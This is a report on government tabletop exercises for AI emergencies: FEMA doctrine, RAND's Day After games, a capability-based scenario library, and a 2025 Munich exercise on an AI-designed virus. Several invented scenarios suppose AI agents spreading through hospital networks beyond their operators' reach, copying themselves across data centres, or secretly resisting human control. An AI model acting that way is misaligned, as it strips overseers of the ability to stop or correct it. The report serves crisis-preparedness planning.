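# AI crisis simulation exercises for governments: open-model biological misuse, AI systems acting outside human control, and public pressure over machine moral standing

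## What a crisis simulation is and how one is built

In a crisis simulation exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency as it unfolds. Exercises on policy questions are usually tabletop exercises, which are facilitated discussions where participants decide what they would do without deploying people or equipment. Emergency planners have long run such exercises on epidemics and chemical spills. More recently, governments, research institutes and AI companies have run them on emergencies that artificial intelligence causes or makes worse. This report covers three kinds of these emergencies.

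In a biological misuse crisis, someone has used an AI model to help create a dangerous pathogen, and officials must contain an outbreak while they work out who else could do the same. They have fewer options if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can monitor how customers use it, suspend an account or switch the model off, but a developer can do none of this to copies that other people run on their own machines.

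Loss of control, also called autonomous deviation, occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Officials then have to choose what to disconnect, often before anyone has established who or what caused the damage (attribution).

Public pressure over moral standing arises when many people believe that an AI system matters morally for its own sake and that its owners can wrong it, and they demand that the government act. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any AI system has such standing, and no government appears to have rehearsed how to respond to this pressure.

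### Tabletop exercises, drills and wargames

Most of the vocabulary for crisis simulations comes from emergency management. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), divides exercises into discussion-based (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and operations-based (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). In operations-based exercises, participants respond in real time, for instance by opening communications or mobilising staff.

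An invented case shows the differences. A health ministry learns that an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, has entered a hospital's computer network, and that nobody at the hospital put it there.

In a drill, the hospital's technicians would practise a single procedure, such as disconnecting one ward's computers, against a standard time. A functional exercise would put the ministry's and the hospital's crisis staff at their desks for a day of realistic messages, with the movement of patients and ambulances only simulated, whereas a full-scale exercise would have the ambulances actually drive. In a competitive wargame, one team would play the ministry and another would play whoever sent the agent, with rules to decide what happens when their plans conflict. A tabletop exercise needs a room, a dozen people and a facilitator who asks what they would do next.

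In a basic tabletop exercise, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In an advanced one, the organisers use prepared messages to change the scenario during play, and they adapt later events to the players' decisions. An advanced tabletop is close to a game, and practitioners use "exercise" and "game" loosely. RAND, the American research organisation that has published most of the exercises discussed below, has used both words for the same events.

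Governments have good reason to start with discussion exercises, rather than drills, when they prepare for AI emergencies. FEMA wants clear procedures in place, and staff trained in them, before a drill. For many AI emergencies, no such procedures exist, but a tabletop exercise can at least show which ones are missing.

### Building one, step by step

**The question.** FEMA tells planners to set the purpose and objectives before the scenario, though planners often have a vivid story in mind before they know what they want to learn from it. It also asks for objectives specific enough to measure. In its model objective, the staff of an invented city send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, following the city's emergency plan. The question for the hospital exercise could be whether the ministry can name, within the first half hour of play, the official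 who is authorized to order a hospital off the network and the legal power that official would use.

**The players and their roles.** The exercise's question determines who needs to take part. The hospital case needs the deputy health minister, the ministry's lawyer and press officer, the national cybersecurity agency, the police, the hospital's director and its head of technology, and someone from the company whose model drives the agent. The organisers can seat them all at one table or split them into cells, groups that each act as one government, agency or company and see only that actor's information. A separate cell for the company would be worthwhile here, since much of the ministry's difficulty depends on what the company knows and when it shares it. The people who plan the exercise normally don't play, because they know what is coming.

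A scenario supplies the conditions that test the objective, enough technical detail to be believable, and general context. For operations-based exercises, FEMA's doctrine adds a "ground truth" document, which fixes the details that must stay the same throughout. A tabletop can use one too. Without it, organisers will eventually give players contradictory answers. In the hospital case, the document would record who operates the agent, which systems the agent has reached and whether it has changed anything.

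The players receive something shorter. The template in FEMA's *Situation Manual* (2020) sets out each stage as a few dated and timed events followed by a list of key issues. In the hospital example, the first page might list three events on Tuesday: at 06:40 a technician notices an unfamiliar program opening appointment files, at 07:15 she identifies it as an AI agent, and at 07:50 the director telephones the ministry. The key issues might be that care continues as normal, nobody knows who operates the agent, and disconnecting the network would also disable electronic prescriptions.

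**Turns and injects.** A turn is one stage of the exercise, after which the scenario moves forward in time (some organisers say "move"). Within a turn the organisers release injects, new pieces of information that force a decision. For operations-based exercises FEMA has planners keep a chronological list of these, with the sender, the recipient, the time and the action they expect from the player. A tabletop can borrow a short version:

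| Scenario time | Sender and recipient | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, Tuesday 08:30 | Hospital director to ministry | Without the network, staff must write every prescription by hand | Disconnect now, or wait for more facts |
| Turn 1, Tuesday 09:10 | Reporter to press officer | A newspaper will publish within the hour | Confirm or decline, and who speaks |
| Turn 1, Tuesday 10:00 | AI company to ministry | The company wants a formal legal request before it names the customer | Which power compels an answer |
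| Turn 2, Thursday 08:00 | Cybersecurity agency to everyone | The agent is active in two more hospitals, and its operator cannot stop it | Leave it to each hospital, or give a national order |

In the last row, a security breach becomes a loss of control, which should make at least some of the players regret what they said on Tuesday. Planners also prepare contingency injects. For example, if nobody has brought up disconnection after an hour, the pharmacy can report a prescription that no doctor wrote.

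**The control team** runs the scenario, releases the injects and decides the effects of the players' actions. Big exercises also give some of its members parts to act. In FEMA's *Exercise Plan* (2020), simulators play reporters or next of kin, mostly from a separate room and under the supervision of controllers. Three people could run the hospital exercise: one to facilitate, one to play the reporter and the patients' families, and one to answer technical questions from the ground truth. They should mark every document and message as exercise material, as FEMA's doctrine recommends, because someone could mistake a stray page about an AI agent loose in a hospital for a real report. Under the same doctrine, journalists stay out of sensitive discussions, and players are told that they decide in a "no-fault environment". These measures matter because officials who fear for their reputations tend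 to recite existing policy.

**Note-taking.** Evaluators in FEMA's system carry a guide, prepared for the particular exercise, that lists the tasks to watch for. Notes can also capture problems that nobody wrote into the scenario. In the hospital exercise, a notetaker might record that the group spent 25 minutes on whether the ministry may give orders to a privately run hospital, and that the lawyer thought it could not. The problem came up because somebody had to give the order, and a summary written from memory a week later would probably have left it out.

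The **after-action report** is the written record of what players decided, which gaps appeared and what should change. FEMA pairs it with an improvement plan, a list of corrective actions that officials track to completion. A useful entry from the hospital exercise would set a date for the legal department to draft a power of emergency disconnection, rather than tell officials to "improve coordination with hospitals," which assigns no specific task.

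### RAND's Day After format

FEMA's method suits an organisation that wants to test its existing plans. RAND has adapted one of its older formats for situations where no plans exist yet. In *"The Day After..." Study*, a project for the US Air Force, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) gave teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a third country, and had them work out a policy response. RAND's current series, run on its Infinite Potential platform, applies the format to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but a common one is an AI that can perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human.

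*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in full. An exercise lasts two hours and takes ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation. In the standard version, they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players speak for the interests of their assigned posts but need not imitate anyone who has held them. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's.

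Turn 1 opens with a briefing by a subject expert, whom the players then question. The facilitator leads them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences of each, so that they can make a recommendation to the president. In turn 2 the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the group repeats the discussion before reviewing its first answers. The second turn can also change the question. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario in which players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, then learn that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants government support.

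RAND writes both turns beforehand, so players get more or less the same second briefing whatever they advised in the first turn. This makes runs with different players comparable, unlike runs of a free-form game, but players never find out whether their advice would have worked.

During play a notetaker listens for three things, and the after-action reports follow the same division:

- **Key issues:** the judgments on which the players' advice turned. In the hospital case, who operates the agent? An issue of this kind points to analysis or intelligence work that a government could do in advance.
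- **Capabilities:** what players wished the government could do, such as cutting one infected system out of a hospital without losing the rest. A response capability is something a government is able to do to a given target in a crisis.
- **Playbooks:** response plans, written in advance, that lay down who does what, and with which authority, in a given type of crisis. The ministry would want one for its first call to the AI company.

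Notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implies. This is sensible because people in a crisis meeting rarely say that they lack a playbook, but it makes the findings depend more on how analysts interpret the notes.

It also matters who takes part. RAND invites people whose offices deal with AI or national security and then adds others they recommend, so the players are not a representative sample of the government. The four Robot Insurgency groups had between eleven and fourteen members. One consisted entirely of current or former officials, including three principals. In another, nine of the twelve members were junior analysts and none had been a principal. The report pools all four groups, so a preference it attributes to "participants" may have come from a former deputy secretary or from a junior analyst playing the role of one.

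RAND keeps the format short so that it can repeat the exercise. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs over the previous year, each using one of nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is an average of 13 or 14 players. A later, undated RAND page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations at "hundreds". Ten of the runs dealt with AI-enabled biological weapons, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) counts 119 participants in them.

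### Why RAND rehearses crises

The case for this effort rests on how governments are likely to make policy on advanced AI. Smith and colleagues expect Washington to make it mainly in response to crises and particular incidents. They argue that the effects of advanced AI could be so large, and their form is so uncertain, that the government is unlikely to rely mainly on rules made in advance. If they are right, a government can best prepare by working out beforehand what it would need to know, what it would need to be able to do and which plans it would use. RAND strengthened the argument in July 2026, when it warned that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies and governments build autonomous agents into complex systems.

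The exercises assume this premise and cannot test it, because each one starts after prevention has failed. A group that meets the day after an attack will naturally ask for tools to respond to it. In some RAND runs, the facilitator partly remedies this by having the players "backcast" at the end, working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done earlier to prevent it or reduce its effects.

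## Choosing which crises to rehearse: a pilot library of scenarios

Someone has to choose which emergency to rehearse before planners can write a ground truth or any injects. Governments usually make such choices with a risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. This works tolerably well for floods, which have decades of records, but many AI crises have no such record. Suppose officials agree that one would cost £100 billion. If they put its chance at 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is £1 billion a year and the crisis belongs near the top of the register. If they put it at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is £1 million a year and hardly anyone would prepare for it.

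Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments are in roughly this position, since experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Their main example is the UK. They report that its National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The British register also treats AI as a chronic pressure rather than a possible source of sudden emergencies. A high rank does not guarantee useful preparation either. Influenza headed the register for years before COVID-19 arrived.

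They propose capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use for other threats. Planners list many different crises and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each. A response capability that keeps turning up is worth having whichever crisis comes.

### The American planning scenarios

The United States tried this after the attacks of September 2001. The Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios: 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The Department of Homeland Security used these to list more than 1,600 tasks, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities that police, fire and medical services should have between them.

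Mengesha and colleagues say that the 12 terrorism scenarios skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, had found less skew when it reviewed an early version in *Homeland Security* (2005). By its count, 30 of the 36 capabilities served natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorist attacks. Search and rescue, for example, is much the same after a bomb as after an earthquake. The skew was in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism.

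The imbalance arose even though the department had declined to rank the scenarios by probability. It considered their consequences instead, because the odds of a terrorist attack were too uncertain. The council also left out floods and industrial accidents because it thought responders already had tested plans for them. State and local officials complained to GAO that the scenarios did not reflect the risks they faced. So a government can set likelihoods aside and still end up with a lopsided list, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. A lopsided list is worse for exercises than for equipment. Search-and-rescue teams may prove useful in other emergencies, but an exercise programme that ran each of the 15 scenarios once would spend four sessions out of five on terrorism.

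### How the library works

Mengesha and colleagues accept that any selection of scenarios is biased and try to make that bias explicit. They start from four classes of threat: loss of control, biological misuse, cyberattacks, and AI-assisted concentration of power. For each class, they choose three axes in advance, each with two values, and look for one scenario for each combination.

| Class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
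|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse | Tangible or intangible harm | Recursive self-improvement or none |
| Power concentration | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate | Autonomous or human-gated |
| Biological | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate | Concentrated or diffuse |
| Cyber | Intended or unintended | Concentrated or diffuse | Autonomous or human-gated |

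"Concentrated" refers to who has or runs the AI capability, and "legitimate" means the actor has authority to use it for the purpose in question. An action is human-gated if a person must approve it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, so four full classes would hold 32 scenarios. The pilot has 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another. Where several scenarios fit a combination, the team prefers the more severe, so the library is weighted towards disasters.

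The team then lists 65 capabilities, each as a function plus a target. "Cut off", for instance, is a function and "AI systems in use" is a target. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
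- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

Effectiveness (E) and side effects (X) are each scored from 1 to 3. An E score of 1 means the outcome is the same as if nothing had been done, and 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis. An X score of 1 means the action takes only money and effort, and 3 means it does harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

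The answers depend heavily on timing, so raters find the first moment in the scenario when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. In the hospital case from the previous section, a ministry could not order a disconnection before 07:50 on Tuesday, when the director first telephones. Raters judge necessity, effectiveness and side effects at this first moment. For deployability, they allow the government extra time, until delay would make the action less effective or more harmful. The ministry might have until the agent spreads to two more hospitals, which happens by Thursday morning.

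### Two rules for choosing

The completed ratings do not say what to buy or rehearse. For that a government needs a decision rule, and Mengesha and colleagues express theirs as counts. For a capability *c*, with *s* standing for a scenario:

No-regret(*c*) = number of *s* with A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

Insurance(*c*) = number of *s* with N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

S is the severity of the scenario, scored 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence. The no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many crises without severe side effects. The insurance rule counts only the worst crises and only capabilities that nothing else could replace, and it ignores side effects.

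The invented table below compares two capabilities across four scenarios. "Convene" means bringing the agencies together under a named lead, and "cut off" means disconnecting AI systems in use.

| Scenario (severity) | Capability | A | N | E | X | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loose in three hospitals (1) | Convene | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| | Cut off | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
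| Pandemic aided by an open-weight model (2) | Convene | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| | Cut off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Agents disable power grids on several continents (2) | Convene | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| | Cut off | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Agents copy themselves across the world's data centres (3) | Convene | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| | Cut off | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |

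Convening scores higher than cutting off under the no-regret rule (4 to 1), but lower under the insurance rule (1 to 2). Cutting off achieves nothing in the pandemic because copies of the model run on private machines. It is decisive in the last two scenarios, but shutting down so many data centres would do damage for years, which disqualifies it under the no-regret rule.

Neither formula includes deployability, which is used separately to identify the capabilities a government has to build or practise beforehand because it could not improvise them.

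### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues say plainly that their results are thin, and they "hold lightly" the resulting ranking. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves rather than asking a panel of outside experts.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or nearly first under most of the five rules they compared. They conclude that a government could start on coordination before its officials agree on likelihoods or on how much risk to accept. They recommend two low-cost steps, naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking whether working relationships exist with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators.

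The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because four of the five count a capability as soon as it is partly effective (E ≥ 2). The fifth counts a capability only if it changes the course of the crisis (E = 3), and it produces a very different ranking. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualifies in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use qualifies in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination helps a little in nearly every emergency, so any rule that counts partial effectiveness will rank it near the top. A government that rehearsed only coordination would be good at bringing institutions together but might then have no measures to order.

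Loss of control was the most demanding class of scenario. In at least one such scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both necessary and at least partly effective, whereas the biological scenarios needed few. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of the 12 may in effect have none, because any gap defeats the response. That inference depends heavily on how they define "necessary". A capability also counts as necessary if other measures that the response needs depend on it, so one indispensable act of containment can make the detection and legal authority behind it indispensable too. The 12 capabilities are therefore more like a chain than a dozen separate needs. This still suggests that exercises should play a loss-of-control scenario from detection to recovery rather than test one link.

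The team also estimated the gap between what the scenarios require and what a government could improvise. It was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biological and 36% for cyber scenarios. This is plausible, because health ministries and cybersecurity agencies have handled emergencies before. But the ratings assume a generic competent government, and no real ministry has been tested.

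### Placing the three crises

A biological crisis caused by deliberate misuse of an open-weight model falls in the intended, illegitimate, diffuse cell, one of eight in its class. The other seven include an accident at a laboratory entitled to use a restricted model. The diffuse cell covers both open-weight models and widely used models that the developer can still switch off, so organisers who borrow the grid should write a separate scenario for each.

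The hospital agent belongs among the loss-of-control scenarios with tangible harm and no recursive self-improvement. Its place on the remaining axis depends on who runs the copies in the scenario's ground truth. If one company runs them all, the case is concentrated and a single order might end it. If they run on many owners' machines, the ministry has many more calls to make.

None of the library's four classes covers public pressure over machine moral standing. Mengesha and colleagues preferred classes with clear trigger events or tangible harms, which make it easier to say when a crisis begins and where a government could step in. That rule is sensible for a pilot, but it excludes a dispute that builds slowly and whose central harm, if there is one, nobody can measure.

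Three of the grid's existing axes could describe public pressure over machine moral standing. The harm is intangible, at least at first. The pressure may be intended, if a company or a foreign state stirs it up, or it may grow without anyone planning it. It may concern one company's product or many models that people run at home. The grid would still need a fourth axis for what the public wants, since a demand to protect an AI system and a demand to ignore its supposed interests call for different decisions. The organisers would also have to supply a dated trigger, such as a court petition.

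The list of capabilities might fit a moral-standing scenario less well than the axes do. In the pilot, no capability was indispensable for a scenario about winning a race to artificial general intelligence. The team suggests that such a result could mean either that the list is missing a capability or that the problem does not call for an emergency response. A moral-standing scenario could well score the same, and an exercise would be a reasonable way to find out which explanation is right.

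### Hand-picked stories and whole worlds

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early case for this kind of planning, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) simply picked three scenarios: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's parameters by a foreign actor, and biological weapons made with a publicly released model. For each, they described the threat, told a plausible story, and asked how the US government would detect and respond to it and where the government would fall short. They accepted the stories because many leading researchers found the underlying assumptions plausible, and did not try to establish how likely they were.

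A set of three scenarios allows more detail than a grid of 32. In the loss-of-control story, a company hands much of its own AI research to a new model, partly because it fears a less careful competitor will do so first. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. This helps explain why Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and regular drills. But a hand-picked set covers whatever threats researchers happen to be discussing. The library has the same weakness in its choice of classes, since all four also come from the literature.

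*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five possible worlds rather than five emergencies. They differ on six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, worker displacement and global cooperation. GO-Science gives no likelihoods. For the first edition, it took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations, and removed the incoherent ones. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13.

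Two of the current worlds are directly relevant to the crises here. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In "Take-Off", the leading systems secretly resist human control, and some people argue for AI rights on the grounds that machines are conscious. The rights argument appears only in passing, in the account of how people use AI, but its inclusion means that an official planning document has raised the subject.

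A world needs a specific event before it can be used as an exercise. GO-Science suggests that departments write their own narratives and test them against sudden shocks, and a library scenario could serve as the shock. The hospital agent would be a different problem in "Open Frontier", where its operator may have downloaded the model, than in a world with two dominant American suppliers. As a first check, Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with the five worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of them. Most would not fit "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms, so anyone who expects that future has reason to give much of the library less weight.

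### The case for likelihoods

American policy has lately moved towards ranking risks. In 2025 the White House announced a shift in critical infrastructure policy from an "all-hazards" to a risk-informed approach in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. The executive order behind the shift called for a National Risk Register within 240 days. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* calls on officials to quantify risk using realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

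There is a good argument behind this, since ministers can spare perhaps a few days a year for exercises, and a day used on a remote catastrophe can't be used on something that may happen next month. Leaving likelihoods out of the library doesn't avoid the issue. If every scenario counts equally, a class with more scenarios gets more weight, and a far-fetched case counts as much as a routine one. Mengesha and colleagues concede that this choice is not neutral. They also note that planners can easily add weights, but fear that doing so would bring back the prediction problem.

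The two approaches can work together. FEMA's training page *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), continued* describes a national assessment that helped set priorities and also supported capability-based planning. Rough comparisons of likelihood may be enough. In the invented table, convening ranks above cutting off under the no-regret rule regardless of the likelihoods, because it qualifies in every scenario where cutting off does and in three more. Under the insurance rule, convening ranks above cutting off only if the pandemic is more likely than the two large agent attacks combined. Officials might be able to make that comparison even if they could never agree on a probability for any of the three events.

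## The Munich exercise on an AI-designed virus, 2025

An attack with an engineered virus could kill tens of millions of people, but it is hard to place on a risk register. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, and the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, ran a tabletop exercise on such an attack. It was their fifth joint exercise. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that December.

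Fourteen people took part. The co-chairs were Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who was then NTI's chief executive, and Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador. Participants included Jane Halton, who chairs the vaccine funder CEPI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Two more came from Twist Bioscience, an American company that makes DNA to order.

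### Biological design tools

The attackers in the scenario used biological design tools rather than a chatbot. These tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, that predict how a biological system behaves or propose a new one. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein.

A general chatbot learns mostly from text and answers in text, so it can explain a subject to a beginner. A design tool returns a structure or a sequence, which is of little use to someone without training. Participants therefore worried that chatbots could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, and that design tools could increase the harm a skilled group could do. Severance and colleagues expect developers to combine the two soon, which would make the distinction less reassuring.

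The tools also differ in who controls them. Many design tools come from academic laboratories, where researchers value open sharing. A laboratory that releases an open-weight tool cannot withdraw it.

### Three moves

The outbreak begins in Ankovia, a fictional country, about 17 months after the date of the exercise. NTI calls its turns "moves".

| Move and date | Cases and deaths | What has happened | What participants discussed |
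|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 15 July 2026 | 54,712 cases, 821 deaths | The virus has reached 13 countries, investigators suspect a deliberate release, and ventilators are running short | The virus, biological design tools and the lack of safeguards on them |
| 2: 12 August 2026 | 363,333 cases, 9,715 deaths | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares a pandemic emergency, and investigators identify an extremist group that used design tools | The particular risks and benefits of these tools, and their effect on what states and other groups can do |
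| 3: 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 cases, 60,206,021 deaths | Distribution of a vaccine begins, and an international commission of inquiry starts work | Measures to prevent another such attack |

Two specialists at Deloitte built the epidemic model behind the counts. At the start, each infected person infects 2.4 others. From day 30, masks, distancing and similar measures cut this by 40%, to 1.44, but the outbreak keeps growing because the number is still above 1. One infection in ten causes paralysis severe enough to require a ventilator, usually for four weeks, and the model includes about 658,000 ventilators worldwide. The vaccine arrives on day 400. At the modelled rate of four million doses a day, it would take more than five years to reach everyone.

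Participants could not change these numbers. All but 9,715 of the 60 million deaths occur between the second and third moves, in a year the exercise skips. A government would have spent that year deciding who gets a ventilator, which restrictions to impose and how to speed up the vaccine.

### Findings and disagreements

Severance and colleagues drew six findings from the discussion:

1. The scenario is plausible, and preventing it deserves action soon.
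2. AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons and raising the amount of harm they could do.
3. Existing security arrangements are not equipped for the threat, but there are several points at which someone could intervene.
4. The developers of biological AI models can lead in working out safeguards.
5. Governments and others need an official international forum on AI and biology.
6. Safeguards should not unduly restrict beneficial science.

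In discussing whether the scenario was plausible, participants recalled that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda had both tried to develop biological weapons. Such groups failed mainly because they lacked expertise or the authorities caught them first. Later research has made the scenario somewhat easier to believe. Scientists used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these worked in the laboratory, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Designing such viruses is still far from designing one that could cause a human pandemic, and participants who call a scenario plausible have not said how likely it is.

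Participants disagreed about how much AI would help an attacker. Some argued that important obstacles would remain, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from instructions. One participant doubted that states needed AI for this, because they seldom lack the expertise. Another thought AI might be more useful to attackers outside government and to defenders inside it, who could use it for tasks such as speeding up detection and vaccine development. The scenario could not settle the disagreement because its extremists already included trained virologists, so it did not address what a beginner could do.

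The participants wanted new international coordination, and none favoured a "wait and see" approach. They thought the WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had too little technical expertise and were too slow to adapt, but they had little interest in a new formal regime. They preferred a forum that would discuss "red lines", levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention. It is unclear who would intervene if the forum had no formal powers.

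Participants disagreed most sharply over six ways to prevent misuse of design tools. As members of the fictional commission, they considered how effective and feasible each option was and how much it might hold back useful science. They then recommended adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further.

| Option | What it involves | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users show who they are and why they need a tool, with stricter checks for riskier tools | The most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to constrain science |
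| Incentives | Grants, tax breaks or faster approval for good safeguards | Supported, especially at national level |
| Built-in screening | The tool checks its own designs and withholds or flags dangerous ones | Valuable but technically immature; one participant said the current versions "aren't very good" |
| Voluntary norms | Codes of conduct and other shared standards | Easy to introduce, but several feared "security theater" |
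| Punishment | Prosecution, sanctions or export controls | Sharply divided, with doubts that countries could agree on enforcement |
| Training-data controls | Limits on who can obtain sensitive pathogen data | The least support; most would reject it or explore it only in very limited contexts |

Participants rated data controls low largely out of concern for science. Several said that restricting basic data would impede medical research, and the group considered the idea barely feasible because so much biological data is already public. But the option described in the report covered only data that was not yet public or that researchers had not yet produced. Severance and colleagues note that participants hardly discussed private or future data. Most participants therefore seem to have rejected a much broader measure than the one on the list.

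In February 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed a version of the narrower measure in the journal *Science*. They would keep most biological data open and restrict only "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", as Newsmax reported in *Scientists* (2026). Some evidence suggests that leaving data out can limit a model. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training. It then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. But one developer's decision to exclude data achieves less if anyone else can download that data, which is a reason to control new data at its source.

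Managed access, the option participants favoured, might not have stopped the attackers in the scenario. The extremists had money and scientific training and posed as a biotechnology start-up, so they could have looked much like legitimate customers. RAND researchers have since warned that well-resourced groups "might be immune to access controls", as Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports. They propose adding a system that pools signs of suspicious activity from different companies. The Munich participants similarly suggested monitoring supply chains and financial transactions. The organisers could have tested managed access by asking the commission whether to approve the start-up's application for access.

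### What the format could and could not test

Participants in the Munich exercise spoke for themselves in the first two moves and as commission members in the third, and none played a government. Several had previously held senior office, but the report lists a government post for only one, Colonel Roman Woelfel, who directs the German military's institute of microbiology.

This kind of exercise is a reasonable way to find out which proposals informed people will support and what objections they will raise. It also lets them speak more freely than official delegates, who would usually need instructions from their capitals. Chinese and American experts agreed on the need for a forum, which is worth knowing, although their agreement does not commit either government. Knowing about the misunderstanding over data is also useful to anyone who wants to propose such controls again.

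The exercise shows much less about how governments would cope. In the first move, patients fall ill in several cities at once, and scientists suspect an attack. A health minister would have to decide whether to announce the suspicion before it was confirmed, and a foreign ministry would have to decide whether to share virus samples with rivals. The discussion themes included neither decision. Investigators identify the attackers between moves, so participants did not have to act while unsure who was responsible. No one had to order a developer to withdraw a design tool and find out whether the law allowed it. RAND's biological games put players in cabinet-level posts, which makes such gaps easier to see.

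The choice of participants also affects how to read the findings. Several participants praised the DNA-synthesis industry as a model of self-regulation, and two of the 14 worked for a company in that industry. No leading AI developer is on the participant list, even though the fourth finding gives model developers the main role. The report usually uses words such as "several" and "most" rather than counts, so readers cannot tell how many participants held a given view.

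Outside experts can produce something more specific than ratings. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) describes a workshop that RAND and the organisation Helena held in May 2026 with 15 policy experts. The experts took measures from an earlier workshop and worked out how each could be put into practice, including the resources it would need, how to judge its success and the likely obstacles. The task suits people out of office, who can draft a detailed plan even though they cannot order anyone to carry it out.

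### The recommendations since then

The report's four recommendations come from its authors and may not reflect the participants' views. It recommends that governments, industry and philanthropists fund research on safeguards, and that governments set up AI safety and security institutes that also cover biology. It also recommends that international partners develop and share good practice through a global platform, and that scientists and security agencies use AI for defence, for example to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

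Participants had called for an "official" forum, but the recommendation is only for a "global platform", and its example is NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum. NTI held that forum's first meeting online in April 2024, before the exercise, with more than 25 people, and attendees were already complaining that no global platform existed. The Munich discussion therefore supported an existing project rather than providing independent evidence that one was needed. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page lists Brian Tse and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who both took part in Munich, among the members.

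In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI used the forum to launch a working group for Chinese, EU, UK and US organisations that test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), participation is by invitation, members may discuss only public information, and the group will not certify models or decide whether a company should release one.

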